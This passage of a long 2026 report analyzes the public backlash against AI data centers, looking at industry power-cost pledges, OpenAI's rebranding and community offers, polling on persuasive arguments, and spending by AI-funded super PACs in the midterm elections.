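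OpenAI promises to consult residents while it can still change its plans, to write a separate compact with each community, and to keep a local contact for the life of the campus. A spokesperson told Sataua that communities would have a say in "how they're built". Their input could affect noise limits, where the buildings go, or how the company spends its grants. In Effingham County, residents helped shape a $4.8 million grant to fund free school meals for all 14,000 students.

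Consultation doesn't give residents the right to refuse a project. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves that right in November by requiring a public vote on data centers above certain sizes, Gioino reported. In Saline Township, protesters were still rallying against the campus in July, six months after OpenAI promised to be a good neighbor.

### Whether anyone can enforce the promises

A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks harming its reputation and making its next permit harder to win. If the promise is written into a utility contract, a tariff approved by regulators, or an agreement with a local government, the utility can demand payment, the regulators can enforce the tariff, or the local government can sue.

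In March, Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) similarly reported that the White House pledge left the main decisions to state and local regulators. The regulators' national association, NARUC, responded that its members knew the problem firsthand and saw a chance to expand existing talks. Some states have gone beyond talks. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reported that large-load tariffs were spreading, and in May Florida adopted a law that Governor Ron DeSantis said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses.

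Critics doubt that companies will accept binding versions of their promises. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that the companies signing the pledge were "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level to force them to deliver". Ratepayers have good reason to doubt a company's promise if the company opposes every workable way to enforce it, though a company might reasonably object to the details of a particular bill.

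In *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), the White House says the pledge is already working and cites four projects. The projects provide different amounts of protection.

- **Mississippi:** The utility Entergy expects about $2 billion in total customer benefits from its agreement with Amazon, which covers new transmission.
- **Wisconsin:** Developers including QTS will pay all the energy and infrastructure costs of their data centers, alongside a five-year rate freeze by the utility Alliant Energy.
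- **Louisiana:** Meta will pay all the costs of connecting its Richland Parish data center.
- **Texas:** Crusoe is powering a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene with its own gas generation and batteries.

The Wisconsin terms are the strongest for households, at least until the freeze ends. In Louisiana, a promise to pay connection costs doesn't settle who pays for the power plants. The Texas campus should have little direct effect on market electricity prices, but gas plants can cause air pollution, the subject of the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. These projects also don't show how much the pledge achieved. For example, OpenAI's partners were already seeking a dedicated rate in Wisconsin in January, before the pledge existed.

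The hardest test of these promises will come when a company cancels a large project after a utility has built for it. OpenAI's compact applies only to future campuses, so households will at first have only the local agreements to judge it by. Those agreements would need to state the size of each guarantee, who holds it and when the utility can use it. For the $500 million of grid works in the earlier example, a $50 million guarantee would cover households for only one year.

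## The companies' case to the public

Seven companies signed a White House pledge in March to pay for power, but few voters heard about it, so it could do little to win them over. In a May poll in the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), only 9 percent of registered voters had heard about the signing. The industry has also tried to change opinion directly, through interviews, advertising and a new name for data centers, though its leaders don't agree on why people dislike AI.

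### How the industry explains its unpopularity

In May, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the Journal that he blamed the backlash on lingering anger at social media companies, negative news coverage, and "doomers" who promote worst-case scenarios. He said people who constantly talk about AI in frightening terms "are going to drive fear". He also wanted the industry to be "a lot more calibrated" in explaining why AI is good for the country, according to the report that JL reposted.

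Others blamed the opponents. At a data center conference in Washington, one executive said the industry was up against "cave people" who oppose all development. Wannie Park, who runs PADO AI, an energy management company for data centers, was astonished that more Americans opposed a local data center than a local nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001. Fortune (2026) reported that Park attributed the difference to "uninformed stakeholders".

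Ernest Popescu, whose company is developing the Indianapolis data center that Ron Gibson backed, put more of the responsibility on the industry. He told the Washington conference there was "a disconnect between what we're saying and what is happening out there". That could mean developers describe good projects badly, or that the projects don't match the descriptions.

The "cave people" theory fits the evidence worst, because many critics would accept a data center on the right terms. In *What's in It for Me?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sagatelova and Becker (2026) found that Americans would support construction if their communities gained substantially and didn't bear the costs. The town of Jay, Maine, spent two years trying to get a data center.

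Park has a better case, since Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* notes that critics have often overstated how much water data centers use. But the article also calls higher electricity bills, tax breaks and noise legitimate complaints, and better information wouldn't remove those.

### What frightening articles do to opinion

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Lehane's claim about fear. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little or no immediate effect. But to check that reading could shift opinions at all, they gave another group excerpts from three articles about AI's dangers, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They recruited Americans online between January and May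 2026 and analyzed answers from 97 people in this group.

After reading the articles, these people rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. For the question about society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had shifted than if it hadn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence that opinion shifted, not the size of the shift.

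The articles didn't have the same effect on views about whether AI would match or replace human workers, including doctors and teachers. The evidence favored no change in those views by about seven to one. It was inconclusive on whether the articles changed views about humans losing control of AI.

So Lehane is partly right, since alarming articles can lower people's opinion of AI within an hour. But the participants answered straight after reading and may have guessed what the researchers expected, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The experiment also suggests that articles about catastrophe are a poor explanation for fears about jobs, which are more common than fears of catastrophe. When the Rainey Center asked voters in May what concerned them most about AI, 30 percent chose job losses, 28 percent deepfakes and 20 percent cybersecurity. The other two answers, racial discrimination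 and the destruction of humanity, drew 22 percent combined.

### Real costs and executives' own forecasts

The rival explanation is that people believed what the industry said about its own products. In an August New Republic article, *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics*, Ford (2026) argued that AI companies "gleefully sold" products as harmful to ordinary people's interests. The clearest examples are the warning about entry-level jobs from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the remark about outworking a GPU from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

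Employers then began to cite AI when they cut jobs. Freethought Blogs' *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) names Amazon, Block, Duolingo and Meta among them, and rejects the idea that doomers and poor messaging caused the anger. By midyear, AI was the reason technology companies gave most often for job cuts, according to Platformer.

Some of these employers may have been "AI washing", or telling investors what they like to hear by blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. That matters a lot for measuring AI's effect on employment but much less for explaining public opinion, because an employee whose boss says that AI took over the work has little reason to doubt it. In the Rainey Center's May poll, 14 percent of voters said they knew someone who had lost a job to AI.

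The employment data so far show a small overall effect and a larger one on young people. A team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson analyzed payroll records for 4.6 million workers, according to Platformer. Employment in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in a year, while employment in the least exposed jobs grew by 0.1 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs, employment was falling by 3.8 percent a year, a rate that would cut it by about 18 percent in five years. The graduates who booed Eric Schmidt were reacting to a real trend, though national unemployment was low, at 4.3 percent.

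AI has also raised prices for people who live far from any data center. The data center boom uses so many memory chips that Apple raised some MacBook and iPad prices by as much as 25 percent, and Microsoft added $100 to $150 to the price of an Xbox.

Surveys differ on how much these wider grievances drive opposition to data centers. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, describes a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but treated a proposed data center as a question about the whole AI industry. A survey covered by Redmond Channel Partner (2026) also found that opposition came more from concerns about AI, big technology companies and economic fairness than from living nearby.

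Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) found in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* that electricity use was the biggest concern. In the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), the strongest influence on support was whether people thought a data center would make their community a better place to live. These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, since people's views on that can depend on noise, a lost view or dislike of the company moving in. But companies could draw conflicting advice from them. Quieter cooling fans, for example, would address complaints about noise but not distrust of AI.

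### Which arguments people like

The Rainey Center, a policy research group, has tested the industry's arguments in two online polls of about 1,000 registered voters each. In May it asked whether each argument made people more or less likely to support data centers. In July it made respondents choose between two arguments at a time, as its *Jobs Wins the Argument* explains.

| Argument | May: more likely to support, minus less likely | July: share of pairings won |
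|---|---|---|
| Critics spread lies; new data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 | 57% |
| Data centers pay large taxes, which lowers neighbors' property taxes | +36 | – |
| Construction creates blue-collar jobs that companies can't send abroad | +35 | 65% |
| AI keeps prices low | +33 | 57% |
| AI keeps the economy growing | +31 | 60% |
| Without data centers, China will win the AI race | +30 | 40% |
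| Data centers make streaming and email cheap | +26 | 34% |
| Without data centers here, Americans' data will be stored in China | +24 | 39% |

The May scores are probably too optimistic because people reported their own change of mind right after hearing a favorable statement, with no opponent to answer it. The July results are more useful because they show which arguments do better than others, but they can't show whether any would work in a real campaign.

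The argument that did best in May is partly false, because many new data centers draw power from the grid, including the Michigan campus that DTE Energy plans to supply for OpenAI. A developer who used the argument could persuade a town at a hearing and then lose its trust when the utility filed its plans.

The China argument, which the White House relies on, did poorly in July. In May, 48 percent of voters wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, while 28 percent wanted to make building at home easier, a gap twice as large as in February. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a German experiment, similarly found that prompting people to think about their country's digital independence barely raised support for more data centers, although Germans strongly preferred German or European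 operators to American or Chinese ones.

The argument about jobs won the most head-to-head comparisons, but it was about work for electricians and air conditioning installers. It doesn't address the worry of office workers who expect AI to take over their work. In a May poll, 60 percent of voters thought AI would destroy jobs and 19 percent thought it would create them. The pollsters then tested three rebuttals, including that unemployment had stayed near 4 percent, and none made much difference.

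Voters' reactions also depend on who makes the argument. In July, they responded best to family members, farmers, landowners and small business owners, and poorly to every institution. This is awkward for the industry because its best-known advocates are executives.

### Advertising and paid supporters

AI companies have bought plenty of advertising for their products. AI dominated the commercials at the February Super Bowl, where 30 seconds cost $8 million (McMullan, 2026, *AI Dominated the Super Bowl Ads This Year*). The main group working on political persuasion outside election campaigns is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future. As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported when it launched.

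The super PAC focused first on regulation, announcing a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March on advertisements asking people to help American AI "beat China" by leaving their contact details. The resulting list cost roughly a dollar per person, and the group called the more than 500,000 people on it "grassroots" advocates.

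Chris Lehane helped to develop this method before joining OpenAI. Many observers credit him with the strategy behind Stand With Crypto, a similar group that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. The group let the industry tell politicians that ordinary voters wanted the same things as its donors. The strategy could work for AI too, but people who fill in an online form may not attend zoning meetings, as opponents of data centers have done all year.

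Build American AI also paid influencers. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the campaign used undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram, some of them by influencers with left-leaning audiences. Build American AI was trying to use the kind of unofficial messenger that people trust. That trust depends on viewers believing that influencers mean what they say, so exposure probably made the campaign much less effective. After Lorenz's report, the Tech Oversight Project attacked the campaign in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The "OpenAI-funded" label needs qualifying because the OpenAI money that Transformer identified came from the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

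By the end of August the group had about $50 million in cash and had turned to data centers. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the campaign would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with paid advertising, research and local organizing. The group wrote in one post that "Data centers are not evil", according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026). In the new campaign it promised to protect families, communities and the environment. The argument seems to have moved a long way since November. The group held up Texas as a model because Governor Abbott wanted companies to pay their own infrastructure costs, even though his recent pause on the industry's projects was still in force.

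The known figures for these campaigns are dollars, views and sign-ups, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between spring and summer, after Build American AI had been advertising for months. It might have risen further without the advertisements, most of which weren't yet about data centers. To measure their effect, the group would have to run them in some places but not in similar ones, and survey both.

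The Data Center Coalition, the developers' trade association, has made a more conventional case. After the midterms, coalition official Dan Diorio told the Associated Press that moratoriums would have "real world consequences", such as the loss of tax revenue and of payments from technology companies (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026). The warning is fair for a town like Jay, but weaker in a state that has exempted data centers from its taxes.

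Developers have also sued local governments that refuse them, as TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* described in August. Lawsuits can get a project built, but they undercut the claim that communities have a choice. OpenAI has relied more on spending, and says it has committed $80 million to Effingham County, Georgia, on top of its taxes.

### From "data centers" to "compute campuses"

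OpenAI prepared a "PR blitz" for the days after the midterms that included a new name for its data centers, according to an Axios report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI Might Rebrand Its Data Centers As 'AI Compute Campuses'* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said "compute campuses" better described "the scale and role" of what the company was building. OpenAI's policy blueprint also argues that the sites replace their hardware regularly, which could give skilled workers and local suppliers steady business after construction ends.

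Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem". He compared the switch to "campus" with Facebook's change of name to Meta, after which it was still a social media company. He said that a new name works best after the product has improved, and that "campus" suggests a university when the neighbors will get a warehouse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, expected the term to confuse residents until they saw "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood".

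It is too early to measure the new name's effect, but Adamson's objection looks right. OpenAI published its promises on power and consultation at the same time as the name, so most sites don't yet have the improvements that might justify it.

Lehane's explanation for the backlash had also changed. In November he wrote that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their future, though he may still have held his earlier views on doomers and the press. These worries are about what companies do, so a calmer tone won't settle them.

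### Offers on jobs and children

If opposition to data centers is a proxy for worries about work and corporate power, paying for electricity does not address those worries. The industry's offers on jobs are smaller and less definite than its offers on electricity.

The largest is a $500 million effort, funded by the big AI labs and announced in June, to test wage insurance and other ways of helping people adjust to AI, according to Platformer. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone who has been laid off takes a job that pays less. If a worker's pay fell from $80,000 a year to $50,000 and the insurance covered half of the gap for two years, the worker would receive $30,000. At that rate, the whole $500 million would help about 16,700 people.

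That is a reasonable size for a trial but far too small for a national program, which only the government could run. Wage insurance also does nothing for graduates who can't find a first job, because it replaces part of a previous wage. Brynjolfsson's team found the clearest decline among these graduates.

The training that companies promise, such as OpenAI's coding credits for Ohio students, can help people near a data center but does nothing for an illustrator in Detroit or a junior programmer in Boston.

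Altman addresses his plan for sharing the gains from AI to governments. In a Financial Times article around the start of July, he again called for an international body to oversee AI safety, partly to keep power from becoming too concentrated and to "ensure that the benefits of AI are democratized". He also promised cures and abundance. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, imagined readers asking "what benefits?" Creating an international body would take years of negotiation, and OpenAI doesn't owe anyone a payment in the meantime.

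Lehane told the Journal that OpenAI was working on solutions to safety problems involving children, but he named no specific measure in the remarks the newspaper published. Some of the company's community spending reaches children, including through school meals in Effingham County. In Pike County, Ohio, families named child care as a priority. But school meals don't address the concerns of parents such as Adam Raine's, who are angry about what a chatbot allegedly told their son. In the Rainey Center's May poll, 80 percent of voters were concerned about AI chatbots and 47 percent wanted the government to regulate them now.

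A commitment on children comparable to the companies' commitments on power would specify what a chatbot must refuse to discuss with a minor, how the company checks ages, and who outside the company can inspect the results. The GUARD Act would require some of this. A company that supports such rules can adopt them before Congress votes.

### Companies that warn and companies that reassure

Lehane's complaint about fear also applies to the companies, which have made some of the most frightening forecasts. In January Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted that AI would create jobs, but Amodei expects it to displace a large share of entry-level office workers. At OpenAI, Altman wants a global safety body modeled on the one for nuclear energy, while Lehane warns against talking about AI "from a fear perspective".

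These positions can be consistent, since an executive can think both that AI is dangerous enough to need international oversight and that critics exaggerate. But people who hear that AI needs the same kind of oversight as nuclear power may reasonably conclude that it is frightening.

Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) takes a more cynical view of the companies' warnings. Groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI have spent millions on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety, but the essay argues that both companies profit from the same "mystique", the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important challenge. Warnings can impress investors and customers, but they also lowered readers' opinion of AI in Hou and colleagues' experiment. A company that sincerely believed in the danger would issue the same warnings, so the warnings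 alone aren't enough to establish a company's motive.

Because of this disagreement, the industry has no common answer on jobs. If Amodei is right, companies should be asking for far more help for displaced workers than a $500 million trial, and reassuring the public would be misleading. If Huang is right, Amodei's forecasts are frightening people for no good reason, and Amodei, a rival chief executive, would be a fitting target for Lehane's campaign against doomers.

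## AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' disagreement over regulation extended to the midterm elections, where two networks of political committees spent tens of millions of dollars, sometimes against each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them.

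The two are closer than their attacks on each other suggest. Both support some limits on AI, including protections for children, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. They differ most over preemption, but their positions on it are not completely opposed.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

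Anthropic is Public First's main backer. In February the company gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others set AI policy, WYSU (2026) reported. By November its gifts had reached $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

Meta created its own political committees, which concentrate on state offices, so federal spending totals largely exclude them. They include the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Two others, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, support Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois, respectively. By early 2026, Meta had set aside about $65 million for the four committees.

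### How the money moves

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), while a nonprofit like Public First Action can usually keep its donors secret. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but not its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

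Public First uses both kinds of organization. From April to June, its nonprofit, Public First Action, gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. The Public First super PAC gave the same group another $3.3 million. Much of the money the super PAC raised that quarter came from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. These figures come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anyone looking up Jobs and Democracy PAC's funding could trace the $3.3 million to named people, but could trace the $10 million only as far as the nonprofit.

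Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its own gift to Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections. The restriction may have had little effect. For example, if a nonprofit had $10 million from other donors and needed $10 million for lobbying, a gift that paid for the lobbying would let it spend all of the other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action doesn't name its other donors, so outsiders can't tell how much money Anthropic's gift freed up for campaigns.

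Leading the Future's main transfers are easier to trace. In the same quarter, it sent $10 million each to Think Big, its committee supporting Democrats, and American Mission, its committee supporting Republicans. Public First's Republican committee is called Defending Our Values. A television viewer could not tell from any of these names that AI money had paid for an advertisement.

Some of Leading the Future's money is harder to trace. The network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting. When a committee pays such a company, its report may not show who did the work or ultimately received the money. A watchdog group alleges that routing the money this way broke federal disclosure rules.

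### What the federal filings add up to

By 6 November, super PACs focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million on federal races. Committees that favor the industry spent $27.9 million, and those that favor stronger rules spent $44.4 million, according to Gage's summary of the filings. Stan reported that a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White showed a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

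The filings available on 6 November were incomplete. Leading the Future's support for Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race came to $3.2 million in those records and $4.8 million in press reports. Committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports, which could raise the totals.

Fundraising figures are much larger than spending figures. Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by late September. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All pro-industry committees together reported spending only a fifth of that. Some of the rest went to Build American AI's advertising and to state contests, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million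 after the election.

The pro-industry committees had more money than their opponents but spent less of it on candidates. As of June, they had spent $22 million and their opponents nearly $28 million. By 6 November, the pro-industry committees had added about $6 million and their opponents about $16 million. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported the late surge in mid-October.

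### New York's 12th District

The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was leaving. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future made him its top target and spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor AI safety rules spent about $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

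Other reports give lower figures for Bores's side because they count fewer groups. Stan attributes about $15 million to Public First. Sledge found that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which leaves about $13 million for Public First after subtracting Leading the Future's share.

Bores came second. Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third. Lasher had been the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him.

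On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He did not owe his victory to either network, so he could risk offending both.

Lasher's victory did little for Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million to keep Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, out of Congress. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, and after the primary he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. Public First also missed its goal. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the group had wanted to be able to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

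The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought the attack may have harmed the industry's interests.

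The attack may have made Bores famous, as they argue, but $19 million of support could also have lifted an obscure candidate. Much of that support probably depended on the attack, since safety groups would have had less reason to spend on a race the industry was ignoring. Calvin also had an interest in persuading the industry that attacks backfire.

Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would go after anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First that it would defend them. A legislator who compared the two sums might conclude that writing an AI safety bill attracts more than twice as much spending in support as in opposition. But Bores still lost, and few politicians would welcome an $8 million campaign against them.

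### Why a high win rate can mean little

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future backed (89 percent) had won their primaries. A committee could match that record even if its advertisements had no effect. If it backed 24 strong favorites, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, and four candidates with even chances, about 23 of the favorites and two of the others would win on average, or 25 in total.

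The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, has used this approach for longer and on a larger scale. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races this year in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A spokesman gave an industry newsletter the overall success rate of about 92 percent, which doesn't show this difference.

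White's tally of 88 seats in *Election results* shows that crypto and AI super PACs got the primary result they wanted in 80, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of their primary money went to the winning side, because they spent heavily on races where they failed. In March, the two industries spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

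White thinks crypto committees spend money on sure winners to reward loyalty as well as to improve their record, and a new member of Congress is likely to remember who helped. Close primaries in safe seats can matter a great deal, because the nominee will almost certainly win the general election. Judging Leading the Future's 25 victories would require knowing how many of those primaries were in doubt before it started spending.

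In the general election the network spent about $10 million, largely in safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked the data center boom. That dislike may explain the network's preference for safe seats, but a group seeking allies in Congress has reason to favor them in any year.

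### How the candidates did in November

The table shows the main results for groups on both sides but leaves out Leading the Future's many safe seats. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance favor stronger AI rules and campaign mainly against candidates, so the defeat of a candidate they oppose counts as a success for them. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that supports the AI industry.

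| Group | Went its way | Went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout (all R) lost |
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | – |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | – | Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson and Roger Marshall (all R) lost |
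| Tomorrow Together | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan (all R) lost | – |
| Guardrails Alliance | Husted, Flint, Feely and Buckhout (all R) and Jimmy Gomez (D) lost | – |

A candidate's party predicted the result far better than the source of the AI money did. Of the 13 candidates in the first three rows, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

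Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with defeating all 11 of their targets. The count includes Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him, so they had ten targets between them. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in that election. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Unlike Leading the Future, these groups didn't pick safe seats, but their perfect record is also poor evidence that their spending changed results.

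According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Buckhout win her North Carolina primary, and Public First spent $960,000 on Marques's primary in Alabama. Both candidates won their nominations but lost in November, so the $509,000 that counted as a success in July counted as a failure after the general election.

White's totals combine crypto and AI spending, so they need similar care. The two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. But about $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so readers can infer little about AI committees from the total.

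The groups' choices also had little to do with candidates' views on data centers. Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, although he wanted a one-year moratorium, and a smaller sum on Roger Marshall of Kansas, who supported local moratoriums. On the other side, Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, and two groups opposed Husted. Evans and Husted were the Republican sponsors of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to make data centers pay for their own power.

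Neither network plans to stop spending. Leading the Future described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and predicted that "2028 will show who actually cares". Brad Carson of Public First said "We showed our might", and his organization called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That claim fits its Democratic candidates much better than its Republican ones. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Sam Altman had already given up on the spending in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

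### Advertisements that left out AI

Many of the advertisements this money paid for had little to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior". Both advertisements came from Leading the Future's network.

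American Mission spent about $372,000 to show the Gober advertisement before the March primary, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI, and the closest it came was a line about Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Similarly, crypto committees' advertisements don't try to persuade voters that crypto matters, according to Semafor's *The year tech started losing*.

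This makes sense for a committee whose only aim is to elect someone. Praising something as unpopular as AI could hurt the candidate, while an appeal to party loyalty is safer. One exception was a Kansas advertisement in which Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it. The group's candidate, Marshall, lost, though it spent only $81,000 on the race.

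Leaving AI out also limits what a victory can achieve. Gober can't claim that his voters wanted light regulation of AI. Candidates backed by industry money also don't necessarily side with the industry on every subject. Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but by August he was promising voters that he would protect the state from data centers.

### Whether the money made AI a bigger issue

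Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That is very plausible in his own race, since the fight between the two networks became national news and gave him a reason to talk about AI at every stop. Other candidates also criticized the spending. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won his race in June.

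Elsewhere, the case that the spending made voters care more about AI is weaker. An advertisement about MAGA can't directly make voters think about AI, so any effect must have come through news coverage of the donors or opponents' attacks on them. Even after the spring's heavy spending, AI ranked only 29th of the 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling. Layoffs, power bills and data center proposals were also making AI more important to voters, including in places where neither network had spent anything.

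The spending probably had more influence on politicians, who follow campaign money closely, than on voters. Leading the Future may have learned from the fight over Bores that attacks draw attention to AI, and its later choices are consistent with that. Its largest expenditure on a competitive race in the fall was $4.8 million in support of Graham, a little over half of what it had spent against Bores.

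## How far the backlash decided the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by 6 November, with some states still counting. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. With 54 seats, Senate Democrats will need six Republican votes to end debate on a bill.

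Hostility to data centers probably helped Democrats, but it probably did not decide control of the House. Democrats won 259 seats there and would have had to lose 42 of them to fall short of a majority. The Senate was closer. With four fewer seats, Democrats would have had a 50–50 chamber in which Vice President Vance broke ties for the Republicans. Data centers featured heavily in campaigns in Ohio, South Carolina and Texas.

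### Voters rejected data centers in nearly every local vote

The clearest evidence of hostility to data centers comes from local ballot measures. In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), the pollster Alex Lundry tracked 47 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and found that the side favoring restrictions won 46, typically with about 77 percent of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters overturned the rezoning of some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

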